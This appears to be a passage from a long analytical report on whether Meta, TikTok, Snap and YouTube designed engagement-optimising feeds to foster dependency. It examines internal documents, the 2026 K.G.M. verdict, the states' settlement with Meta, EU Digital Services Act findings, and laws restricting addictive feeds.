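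If that account is right, the goals from 2014 and 2016 don't contradict what he told Congress, because he was speaking in the present tense. A listener could still have concluded that Meta had never had such goals, which is false.

The later documents are harder to reconcile with Zuckerberg's account. They show a team ahead of its goal for time spent in 2019, though by his account the company abandoned those goals in 2017. Joshua Simons, a research scientist at Facebook from 2018 to 2022, also testified that teams earned bonuses for significantly boosting engagement, in which he included time spent. Zuckerberg told Congress only about the goals he himself gives his teams, so he could answer that a team set the 2019 goal without him. But that would make his statement much less reassuring than it sounded.

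The Instagram milestones are more ambiguous. The districts' lawyers call them targets, while Zuckerberg denied that they reflected an effort to maximise scrolling. They include growth between 2023 and 2026 from 1.5 billion to 1.95 billion daily users, and from 40 to 46 minutes a day per user. Total use would therefore rise by about half, from 60 billion to about 90 billion minutes a day. Most of the increase would come from new users, since the number of users rises by 30% and minutes per user by only 15%. A company can forecast such a rise without making it a goal. To tell whether the milestones were forecasts or goals, one would need to know whether anyone's bonus or any product launch depended on reaching 46 minutes.

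No court had settled the question of deception by the spring of 2026. In a separate case that US states brought against Meta, the judge declined to rule on particular statements because neither side had identified them (*Order Denying Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment*).

Even if Meta had ended its goals for time spent, it would still have had goals for engagement. One Meta employee wrote that nobody wakes up wanting to open Instagram as often as possible, but that product teams were trying to get people to do that. In another internal message, an employee described the core algorithm as "literally just mathematically optimizing" for posts viewed and sessions, for teenagers as for everyone else. Zuckerberg rejected the claim that Meta designed its algorithm simply to maximise engagement. An expert witness whom Meta hired and later withdrew conceded that the company's ranking systems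 have engagement objectives.

Zuckerberg described time spent as a "proxy" for whether people find the service valuable. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked him whether people also do something more when it is addictive. Zuckerberg said that could be true, but he didn't think it applied to Meta. Engineers at Kuaishou and JD.com made the same assumption about return visits that he made about time spent, that they reflect value. The figures in the table don't show whether this is true.

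### Teenagers and younger children

Some of Meta's goals focused on teenagers. Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, wrote that Zuckerberg was suggesting teenagers' time spent as the top goal for 2017. Another document estimated that someone who joined Facebook at 13 had a lifetime value of about $350, more than someone who joined later in their teens, because the youngest were the most likely to stay. A document titled "The Young Ones are the Best Ones" makes a similar point about the value of young users, and states' lawyers used the phrase when their trial against Meta opened in August 2026 (The Irish Times' *US states accuse Meta of hiding research on teen social media addiction* (2026)).

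Zuckerberg told the Los Angeles jury that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. But a 13-year-old who brings in little this year may bring in a lot over the next 20 years, so the small current share is a weak argument that Meta had no commercial reason to keep teenagers on its apps.

Other documents concern children below Meta's minimum age of 13. According to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'*, Lanier showed the jury a 2020 document in which 11-year-olds were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook. He also showed a 2018 document with the argument that to win big with teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". Asked about older documents on increasing the time 10-year-olds spent on Instagram, Zuckerberg said he didn't remember the context of an email from more than ten years ago.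 He maintained that Meta bans children under 13 and tries to detect those who lie about their age.

The 2020 figure measures retention, so it isn't evidence that the children wanted to stop. An 11-year-old who lies about their age to join is also likely to be keener than the average new adult. The document does show that Meta was studying how well it retained users its rules excluded.

### TikTok's formula and its targets

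TikTok's goals became public through a leak. In December 2021 The New York Times reported on "TikTok Algo 101", a document by the company's engineers in Beijing. TikTok confirmed that it was genuine and said it was meant to explain the algorithm to employees without technical training. According to the Times, the ultimate goal was to add daily active users, and the engineers had chosen two closely related measures to optimise for, retention and time spent. They gave a simplified formula for scoring a video:

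Score = chance of a like × value of a like + chance of a comment × value of a comment + expected playing time × value of playing time + chance of playing × value of playing

The formula is the usual weighted sum, and without the weights it doesn't show how much TikTok values a like relative to a minute of viewing. The stated aims are better evidence of the company's purpose. A public explanation of the score as the likelihood that a user will enjoy a video omits the engineers' aim of getting users to return and stay longer.

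Later documents are consistent with the leak. The districts' lawyers quote TikTok staff describing "stay duration", the time people spend in the app, as a "top-level metric". They also cite a target for increasing average daily use between 2021 and 2022, although the number of minutes is redacted in the public version of the brief.

### What staff knew about dependency

In 2017 a data science intern at Facebook published an internal note titled "Have we made people addicted to Facebook?" The intern's team surveyed 1,300 users, built a model from their answers, and estimated that nearly 200,000 people could be called addicted. The intern asked to discuss this with Mosseri, who then ran the News Feed. Mosseri later testified that he couldn't meet every intern who contacted him. An estimate extrapolated from 1,300 users is weak evidence of how many people were dependent, but the intern's request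 does show that someone raised the question with a senior manager.

In April 2019, an executive emailed Zuckerberg the results of Facebook's survey of 20,000 Americans, which put problematic use at "55% mild, 3.1% severe". Facebook published only the 3.1% figure, in a paper by Cheng and colleagues, who called it an upper bound. The districts' lawyers call this a falsehood. It looks more like a narrow definition, because the paper explicitly counted only people with both serious harm and a problem with control. But readers of the paper couldn't have learned that Facebook's researchers saw a milder form of the problem in more than half of its American users.

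The larger 2019 study, which the Wall Street Journal revealed in 2021, covered 42,000 people in many countries. Besides the 12.5% with problematic use, another 11% reported harm to their lives "very often" but only sometimes lacked control. In late 2019, researchers also interviewed 24 people with problematic use. Many had tried to cut down and none had found a full solution, so they fit the definition of dependency closely. One said that videos took up a lot of time because they started automatically. The researchers chose these people because they had problematic use, so the interviews can't show how common it was.

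Mosseri told the Los Angeles jury that clinical addiction and problematic use are different things. That distinction is sound, since neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction. Meta's internal definition of problematic use required frequent guilt or loss of control, and frequent harm to sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity. A person can meet it without having a disorder. But ruling out clinical addiction does not rule out dependence. Reputation also played a part in the choice of words. When one Meta employee asked whether to call the problem addiction, the answer was "we would never want to say that!"

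In 2023 Meta began following 4,000 American teenagers through a school year. In early results, 37% used Instagram with little attention to what they were doing, and 28% had trouble with what the researchers called capability, meaning confidence that they could control their use if they wanted to. In a separate survey of 30,000 teenagers in 12 countries, 20% had trouble with capability. The capability measure is close to a measure of dependency, but it does not cover whether teenagers want to cut down.

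The brief also quotes staff at TikTok. In surveys from 2020, "fear of getting addicted" was among the leading reasons people gave for deleting the app. In 2021, TikTok's Trust & Safety team wrote that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that users needed better tools to manage it. This conclusion carries more weight than a comment in a chat because it comes from a written analysis by the team responsible for safety.

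Another TikTok document refers to a "habit moment", which comes after about 260 videos in a user's first week. The same figure appeared in Kentucky's October 2024 complaint against TikTok, in passages that Kentucky Public Radio and NPR could read because the state had not redacted them properly. At eight seconds a video, 260 videos take about 35 minutes. The TikTok users who donated their histories to Zannettou and colleagues averaged 107 videos on their first day, so at that rate they would have needed two or three days to reach 260.

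The districts' lawyers, not TikTok, describe the habit moment as the point where use becomes automatic rather than voluntary. Growth teams often look for an early level of activity that predicts who will stay. People who like an app will watch more videos in the first week and keep using it, so such a threshold can exist even if watching the 260th video changes nothing. To show that the videos formed the habit, TikTok would have had to randomly vary how many videos each person watched.

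### Warnings about the recommender itself

Most of this research covers a whole app, but some Meta employees wrote about ranking in particular. One document attributes a 40% increase in daily time on Facebook to the change from a chronological feed to a ranked one. In the 12-country survey, users who felt less in control of Instagram also tended to make more use of Reels and Explore, which both rely heavily on recommendations. This is a correlation, and it also held for notifications.

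Another Meta document contains a warning that "sophisticated reinforcement learning might increase the problem of tech addiction" in the feeds, the same concern that the formal models describe. In December 2020 a data scientist with a doctorate in economics warned that maximising time spent could reward a feed for "adding some randomness or filler, so that the value is stretched out", and added that it would be surprising if this didn't happen. A colleague with a doctorate in neuroscience replied that some users were clearly addicted, and that pursuing more sessions gave Meta a reason to make its product more addictive without adding much value.

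These are warnings about an incentive, not reports that anyone had added filler on purpose. Testimony from Meta's expert also limits how far they apply. The expert said that Meta's ranking scores each post separately and doesn't consider the sequence. A system like that can't plan a run of dull posts before a good one, but it could still produce that pattern if engineers kept whichever version of the ranking led to the most sessions.

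### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta designed an experiment, Project Mercury, to measure how its apps affect people. Researchers planned to ask randomly chosen users to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as normal. The polling company Nielsen would help run surveys, and the researchers would also collect usage data from the apps and participants' phones. The researchers considered this design much better than those used in outside studies.

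In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped the project and internally attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about the company. Stone said publicly in November 2025 that Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed (Insurance Journal).

The objection has some merit, but it is a better reason to run a second study than to abandon the first. Participants knew whether they had given up Facebook, and those who had read that it was bad for them might have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. But almost every study of this kind has this problem, and Meta's researchers could have foreseen it when they praised their own design. They could also have asked participants in advance what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no benefit improved anyway.

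Some people inside Meta doubted the explanation too. Nick Clegg, who ran its global affairs, asked whether people's perceptions could really explain the whole effect. A researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that keeping bad results quiet would make Meta look like the tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cigarettes.

In December 2020 a US senator asked Facebook in writing whether it could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with more signs of depression. Facebook answered "No". The districts' lawyers call this a lie and cite Project Mercury as proof. Project Mercury is poor proof, because the pilot measured the effect of a week without Facebook, not a correlation among teenage girls. A 2019 document is more relevant. In it, Meta's researchers reported that young people blamed Instagram for increased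 anxiety and depression, although blame isn't a measured correlation either. Facebook's answer may have been literally defensible, but it omitted research the senator would obviously have wanted to see.

Project Mercury is also weaker evidence about dependency than its fame suggests. The published results concern mood, not whether participants had wanted to use Facebook less or how hard they found it to stay away. The experiment didn't separate the effects of the recommender from those of the rest of the service.

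### Decisions taken with that knowledge

The clearest example of a rejected remedy concerns "Take a Break", a reminder to stop after 20 minutes that Meta developed in 2021. Staff knew it would work best if it was on by default, since most people never look for such settings. They wanted to test that version on new teenage users but couldn't, because managers regarded it as a "one-way door", a feature that would look bad to withdraw once launched. According to one planning document, no version could cause a material loss in the company's main growth and usage metrics.

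Meta launched the reminder as an option that users had to find and switch on. Its staff had predicted that more than 99% of teenagers wouldn't use it, and an expert for the districts later put adoption at 0.45%. At the launch, Meta announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Both figures can be right, but Meta's covers only the small share of users who set the reminders.

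An earlier tool showed people how long they had spent on Meta's apps. By March 2020, staff had found that its counts were wrong. They considered withdrawing it without a replacement but decided not to because Meta would lose credibility with its mental health partners. Anyone using the tool to cut down would have been relying on numbers that Meta knew were unreliable.

Researchers reported in 2020 that teenagers complained "bitterly" that Instagram's feed was not chronological, and that many would change this before anything else. A former researcher testified that colleagues laughed at a proposal to restore chronological order and explained that it would lower engagement. The teenagers complained partly because they were missing posts from close friends, so a chronological feed might have served them better without making anyone less dependent.

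Leaving Facebook or Instagram was harder than it needed to be. The 2017 intern described Facebook's steps for deleting an account as "fairly aggressive as we try to stop people from leaving". An expert for the districts counted 13 screens for deactivating an Instagram account. Many companies try to keep departing customers, but Facebook's own research had found that people with problematic use were much more likely than others to have temporarily deactivated their accounts, so extra steps would fall disproportionately on people trying to regain control.

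Requests for staff are the most direct record of what senior managers knew. The executive who sent Zuckerberg the "55% mild, 3.1% severe" figures in April 2019 asked for 24 more people to work on well-being, but Zuckerberg didn't answer. Mosseri wrote that he didn't see Instagram paying for it any time soon, and the team had to manage with the people it had. In August 2021 Clegg told Zuckerberg that work on well-being, including problematic use, was understaffed and not on track. He sent a smaller request in November and, according to the brief, got no reply to either.

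A refusal to fund one team doesn't show what Meta spent elsewhere, and chief executives often turn down reasonable requests. Stone says the full record will show more than a decade of research and "real changes to protect teens". Meta points to its newer Teen Accounts, which apply protections by default. If those defaults work without driving teenagers away, it is unclear why Meta wouldn't test a default reminder in 2021.

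In early 2020 Meta tested hiding the number of likes on Instagram posts, which its researchers believed would reduce harmful social comparison. The test cut advertising revenue by 1% and time spent by 0.29%. Meta shelved the change and released it the following year as an option. The decision shows that even a small loss of usage could matter. It concerned a different harm from dependency, but the same metrics would have counted against a feed that helped people stop scrolling.

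TikTok judged its screen-time tools in a similar way. In a test of a prompt encouraging minors to manage their screen time, staff listed stay duration as a guardrail metric, which meant protecting the time on TikTok that the tool was supposed to reduce. They reported no statistically significant change. Time did fall slightly in another test, and staff noted in their report that the drop was within guidance and hadn't affected retention. The same report includes the line "minors do not have executive mental function to control their screen time".

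According to redacted passages in Kentucky's complaint, TikTok's time-limit tool, which by default prompted teenagers after 60 minutes, reduced their average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. NPR also reported that TikTok measured the tool's success partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. TikTok said that Kentucky had taken outdated documents out of context, and cited its default screen-time limits as evidence that it protects young users.

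An average fall of 1.5 minutes could include a large benefit for a few people. The average would fall by that much if 2.5% of teenagers cut their use by an hour and the rest changed nothing. TikTok could defend the tool convincingly by showing a large reduction among teenagers who had wanted to cut down. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, adults who could set their own limits reduced their use by 16%, compared with about 1.4% for TikTok's tool, although those adults had agreed to take part in a study.

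### Casual remarks

The most famous line in the litigation is "IG is a drug", from a chat between two Meta researchers. A colleague replied, "LOL, I mean, all social media. We're basically pushers." According to Katzenberger, the senior researcher who made the first remark testified that the comments were sarcastic. The districts' lawyers ran the two people's remarks together as a single quotation, joined by an ellipsis and without the "LOL", so a joking exchange reads like one person's admission.

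One of the researchers also wrote in the chat that orders from the top were all about "making sure people keep coming back for more". The researcher said this would be fine if the use were productive, but that most of it was "mindless scrolling and ads". The same person said they had discussed dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, in a presentation to managers, and that Mosseri had reacted badly. The complaint about the company's priorities is harder to explain as sarcasm than the comparison with drugs, though it is one researcher's view.

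A quotation from an internal document can be hard to interpret when its source is missing. In an expert report for the plaintiffs, a communications professor quoted a TikTok document that said, "We give spinach to kids in China and opium to kids in America." TikTok replied that the document was only recording a false claim made by others. Katzenberger notes that Tristan Harris, a former Google employee and critic of the industry, had made the same comparison on American television in November 2022. If TikTok is right, the sentence records bad publicity and is not evidence of the company's plans.

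In the best-known remark from Snap, an employee discussing Snapstreaks usage data in January 2017 wrote that the company had "tapped into some mass psychosis where 17 million people must keep the streaks going". Nearly half of those users were teenagers. The employee added that a coming product would make streaks even more fun. Snap didn't immediately respond to Katzenberger's request for comment. The joke shows that someone at Snap had noticed how compelled people felt. But it concerns a feature around the feed, not the ranking of content, and the employee's name is redacted in the public copy.

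The plaintiffs' allegations against YouTube, TikTok and Snap are generally less detailed than those against Meta. In October 2025, at a hearing on whether to decide claims without a trial, a Los Angeles judge let lawyers display internal company documents, including some from YouTube. In several, companies discussed negative links between their platforms and users' mental health (Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025)). One Google slide in the districts' brief reads "TikTok can be extremely addictive". This shows that Google's staff took the idea of an addictive video feed seriously, but not that they considered YouTube addictive. Google told Katzenberger that the lawsuits "fundamentally misunderstand" how YouTube works and that the allegations were untrue.

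Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, came closest to a confession when he said in 2017 that its creators had set out to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible, giving them "a little dopamine hit" when someone liked a post. "We understood this consciously, and we did it anyway," he said. Zuckerberg testified that he saw the headlines and didn't need to investigate. Parker's account deserves some weight because he was there at the start. But he stopped being president in 2005, four years before Facebook introduced the like button and long before machine learning ranked its feed, so his account is weak evidence of how its recommender came about.

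Former employees with more recent experience have testified against Meta too. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, who led safety and well-being at Instagram from 2020 to 2023, said it was generally difficult to make safety changes that might significantly affect growth or daily use. Arturo Béjar, who once ran Facebook's team for protecting users, told the court in the states' trial that Meta's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch (2026), in *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). Both gave their own view of the company, and plaintiffs call witnesses who agree with them. But Jayakumar was describing what happened to proposals in her own job, and Meta's own staff recorded one example at the time, the refusal to test a default version of Take a Break.

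## Court verdicts, settlements and regulators' findings

Juries, judges and regulators have weighed much of this evidence, but in the leading cases they could rule against a company without deciding whether it wanted its users to become dependent. American civil courts have mainly considered whether a company was careless or misled the public. The European Commission has considered whether platforms properly assessed and reduced the risks of their services.

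### The Los Angeles verdict

K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms was the first American lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a jury. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court by her initials, said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled for undisclosed sums before the trial, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The jury found for her on 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial.

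The main claim was negligence, which means failing to take the care a reasonable company would have taken in the same position. Her lawyers also wanted to argue product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defective design even if it took reasonable care. But as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains, the jury never considered that claim because the court ruled that social media platforms aren't products.

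Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contains seven questions about Meta. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise this?
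5. Did Meta fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable platform have given one?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jurors answered yes to all seven. They also found YouTube negligent and held that it should have warned its users.

None of the seven questions concerns intent. For questions 3 and 4, it was enough that Meta should have known, so the jurors could have answered yes even if they thought nobody at Meta had foreseen the harm. The form mentions harm but not addiction. In California, a "substantial factor" has to be more than trivial but needn't be the main cause.

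The jury came closer to a finding on intent when it considered damages. On a separate *Verdict Form*, the jurors found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". K.G.M. had to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the other questions. The jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million, and Google's was $1.8 million.

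In California law, malice can mean intending to injure someone, or despicable conduct by someone who knowingly disregards other people's safety. Fraud can mean deliberately concealing an important fact. The jurors gave a single answer covering malice, oppression and fraud, so the verdict doesn't show which they found. Knowing disregard would match the weaker meaning of "designed", accepting dependency as a side effect. Concealment would concern what the companies told people, not what they were trying to build. The jury could therefore punish both companies without concluding that anyone wanted K.G.M. to be unable to stop using their products.

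On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, she wrote that there was substantial evidence that Meta's design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms, including addiction, whatever content K.G.M. had seen. She also wrote that YouTube's features would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". Her ruling doesn't necessarily mean she agreed with the jury, because "substantial evidence" means only that reasonable jurors could have reached the verdict.

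Both companies filed notices of appeal in July. They had argued throughout the case that federal law and the First Amendment protected them, and a Meta spokesperson said the company expected to win on those grounds. YouTube had also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

### Scrolling, autoplay and recommendation

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, so the court in the K.G.M. case had to separate the design of Instagram and YouTube from the content on them. According to the jury instruction quoted in Calvert (2026), *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling*, jurors could hold a company liable for harm from the design or operation of its platform, but not for "recommending any third-party content" to K.G.M. The features at issue included infinite scrolling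 on Instagram and autoplay on YouTube.

If the jurors followed this instruction, they didn't blame the recommender for choosing particular posts. But they may still have blamed it for encouraging compulsive use. R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* reports that K.G.M.'s lawyers included recommendation systems among the features that they said encouraged such use. The jurors gave a single answer about "design or operation", so there is no record of which features they held responsible.

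The companies had tried to get more specific rulings before the trial. Meta asked Kuhl to decide 20 separate points about particular injuries, features and warnings, including whether the law barred claims about recommended content. Google asked for a ruling on its curated feeds. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl refused both requests because California judges can't decide part of a claim before trial unless doing so resolves the whole claim.

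Meta argued that infinite scrolling had only led K.G.M. to watch content, so any harm came from the content. Kuhl replied that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself be a cause of the harm. K.G.M. had testified that scrolling harmed her and that autoplay contributed to her addiction. Meta also pointed out that she had used Instagram instead of Facebook because she preferred the content there. Kuhl answered that this might explain why she started, but that there was other evidence about why she continued.

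That legal rule is workable, but it's hard to apply to cause and effect. In the earlier invented example, endless scrolling adds 5 minutes a day to an app that shows posts in chronological order and 20 minutes to one with personalised ranking. A juror who may blame the scrolling but not the recommendations has no obvious way to choose between those two figures. Calvert's interpretation, that the jury found third-party content wasn't what harmed K.G.M., goes further than the jurors' answers. The design can be a substantial factor even if the content was one too.

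On the failure to warn, K.G.M.'s mother testified that she learned of the dangers from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had begun using the apps, and that she would never have given her a phone had she known. Her testimony supports the claim that a prominent warning would have made a difference in this family. But if Anderson and Wood are right about the word "addiction", a warning that calls an app addictive could make some users feel less in control of their use.

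### New Mexico and the question of deception

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The jurors found that Meta had misled users about its products' safety for young people and had enabled the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, according to McGraw Hill's *Meta, Google Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). The award was more than 60 times as large as the one in Los Angeles, but it isn't evidence about dependency. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) said that the two verdicts together had ended the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children".

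Deception was also central to the case that 29 states brought against Meta in federal court. A deception case is mainly about whether a company told the public something false or misleading, and usually has little to do with why it designed its product as it did. In this case, however, one of the disputed statements was about Meta's reasons for its design choices. In 2018 Meta told the BBC that "at no stage does wanting something to be addictive factor into" its design process. To prove this false, the states would have had to show that at some stage someone did want something to be addictive. No other American case has come as close to testing the strongest form of the accusation.

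The other disputed statements concerned whether Meta's products are addictive. In 2021 Adam Mosseri told Congress he didn't believe that research suggested Instagram was addictive, and Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, said she disagreed with calling its products addictive. Meta argued that these denials couldn't be false because the diagnostic manuals list no such disorder. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in her June 2026 *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*. She reasoned that an ordinary listener could take the denials to mean that Meta doesn't design its apps in ways that make teenagers use them compulsively and to their detriment, a claim that could be false whatever the manuals say.

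She also declined to distinguish between "addictive", "excessive", "problematic" and "compulsive" use, because the experts, the research and Meta's documents use the words interchangeably. This makes sense when the issue is what the public understood. But it would have made a verdict hard to interpret, because a teenager can use an app excessively by someone else's standards without wanting to use it less.

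By Meta's count, 13 of the states also require some proof that the speaker knew the statement was false. Meta argued that some employees' private opinions couldn't be attributed to the executives who spoke publicly. Gonzalez Rogers answered that the executives themselves may have known. Zuckerberg and Mosseri had both received research on problematic use, and Zuckerberg agreed in his deposition that it was a real issue for a meaningful portion of users. She ruled only that there was enough evidence of knowledge for a jury to consider the question, even under the strictest state's standard.

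The states argued separately that parts of Meta's design were unfair to young users. Because of Section 230, Gonzalez Rogers had restricted these claims to filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for limiting time, and Instagram's option of having several accounts. The claims therefore didn't cover the recommender or infinite scrolling, although Kuhl had allowed the Los Angeles jury to consider infinite scrolling. The time-limiting tools were the most relevant to dependency, because the states said Meta had offered them mainly for good publicity.

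### The $17 billion settlement and later cases

The states' trial opened in Oakland in August 2026 and lasted about a week. On 26 August Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned the lawyers about the details and approved the deal with the 29 states the same day (Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). The figure of 47 states also counts states that had brought or could have brought their own claims.

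According to Ortutay, Meta agreed to a daily time cap, enforced pauses, and limits on notifications and like counts. It also agreed to check ages more reliably, strengthen parental controls and restrict harmful material about subjects such as eating disorders.

The settlement does not change how the recommender ranks content, but the cap may affect the ranking indirectly. Once a child has reached the limit, a more compelling feed can't increase the child's time on Meta's apps that day. It can still bring the child back the next day, so a system that rewards return visits would keep much of its value. The cap covers only Meta's apps, and in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, about half the time people saved through limits went to other apps on the same phone.

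The parties settled before a verdict, so no jury decided whether Meta had deceived anyone. Announcing the deal, Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said Meta had "intentionally deceived the public". Meta had rejected this allegation by the states when the trial opened, and agreeing to pay isn't an admission that it is true.

The size of the payment doesn't resolve the question either, because even a company that was almost certain of winning might have preferred to settle. The $17.1 billion is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue, a lot to pay to end a case one expects to win, but Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Although legal experts thought that figure unlikely, if not impossible, the payment is only about 1.2% of it.

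The second Los Angeles trial also ended without a verdict, because the defendants settled. Meta settled in October during jury selection, which left Snap as the only defendant (Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). On 2 November Snap settled with two teenagers who said that it had designed Snapchat to be addictive and had caused their depression, anxiety and eating disorders (Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, and TikTok had already settled (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026).

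### The European Commission and systemic risk

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and how their recommenders contribute to them. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can therefore find a breach without showing that a company wanted to harm anyone or that a particular user was harmed.

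The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it finds that the company intentionally or negligently breached its legal duties. A platform that carelessly produced a poor risk assessment could meet this condition even if everyone who worked on its feed had good intentions.

The European Commission published its first findings on addictive design in February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's "highly personalised recommender system". The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok hadn't adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

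It based these views on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to its questions, as well as published research and interviews with experts, including some on behavioural addiction. It also judged that TikTok's existing remedies didn't work, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time prompts and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. In TikTok's own test, its time-limit tool barely reduced teenagers' average use.

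TikTok has good reason to monitor night-time use and how often people open the app. But the study by Yang and colleagues showed that viewing patterns don't reliably identify individuals with a problem. These measures are better evidence that TikTok should have looked into a risk than of how many users are dependent. Evidence of that kind may be enough for the Commission under Articles 34 and 35. The Commission wrote in its summary that the features "may lead to compulsive behaviour", which is a much weaker claim than saying that they did.

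The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service. It suggests phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. Adapting the recommender goes further than anything in the American settlement, though the Commission doesn't specify a new training target or different weights in its summary. TikTok rejected the findings as false and said it would challenge them.

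In July the Commission issued preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook under the same law. On 6 November it issued further preliminary findings on TikTok, this time focusing on the recommender. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with a kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults.

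Audits with test accounts support the first part of this. But the November findings are about how repeated exposure affects mental health, not dependency. Someone could fall into one of these "rabbit holes" during a short visit and still close the app easily, and a person could spend every evening on a feed that is varied. The February findings are more relevant to dependency, although they treat the recommender as one feature among several.

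Preliminary findings set out the Commission's case so that the company can examine the evidence and respond. They aren't final decisions, and the Commission said in February that they didn't prejudge the outcome.

### Laws that define an addictive feed

New York and California have tried to avoid arguments about intent and causation by defining "addictive feeds" in law. Both passed acts in 2024 that restrict these feeds for people under 18 unless a parent consents. Both define an addictive feed, roughly, as one that selects or orders users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. There are exceptions, such as posts from accounts the viewer has chosen to follow.

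This definition does not depend on whether a feed is addictive. A feed that ranked videos by how worthwhile each viewer would find them would count as addictive because it uses information about the viewer. An endless feed of the newest posts from followed accounts would not count, even if teenagers could not stop using it. A court can apply this rule without hearing from psychiatrists, but the rule also removes any reason for a company to build a healthier personalised feed for children.

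The experiments by Guess and colleagues and by Kalra suggest that the rule would reduce use, but neither tested whether losing a personalised feed made people less dependent.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to set up algorithms that induce users to become addicted or to spend excessively. The rules protect adults as well as children, and they require companies to let people switch off personalised recommendations. In late 2024 the Chinese internet regulator began a campaign against several problems with algorithms, including addiction.

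The Chinese ban doesn't define addiction, and the rules cap fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), though the ban sounds much stricter than the American laws. In 2023 Kuaishou's engineers openly described a recommender they had trained to bring people back sooner, so they evidently didn't think the ban covered rewarding a system for return visits.

| Law | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
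| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Personalised feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent | Takes effect 180 days after the attorney general issues final rules, which she proposed in September 2025 |
| California, SB 976 | Personalised feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent | An appeals court upheld most of it in September 2025 but blocked a rule on like counts; as passed, it requires age checks from January 2027 |
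| China, algorithm rules | Algorithms that induce addiction, at any age | In force since March 2022 |

### Free speech, causation and hindsight

Many critics of these cases don't defend the companies. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) begins by calling Meta a terrible company. It argues, as does Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), that lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as design defects, and so got round Section 230 without Congress repealing it. The columnist David French, whom Calvert quotes, similarly argues that a social media site delivers speech, not a drug.

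The First Amendment objection is more convincing for recommenders than for autoplay. A recommender chooses what to show and in what order, as an editor does, and in Moody v. NetChoice (2024) the US Supreme Court treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression that the First Amendment can protect. Kuhl answered that endless scrolling isn't comparable to a publisher's choice of what to include, because it affects how people use the platform whatever they are looking at. That answer wouldn't work for a legal order requiring a platform to change its ranking.

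The Supreme Court left open whether free speech protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. A recommender that only maximises the time users spend may be one of these, whereas YouTube's decision to demote videos claiming that the Earth is flat looks much more like editing. A company's claim to free speech may therefore be weaker the more its feed puts engagement ahead of the company's own standards.

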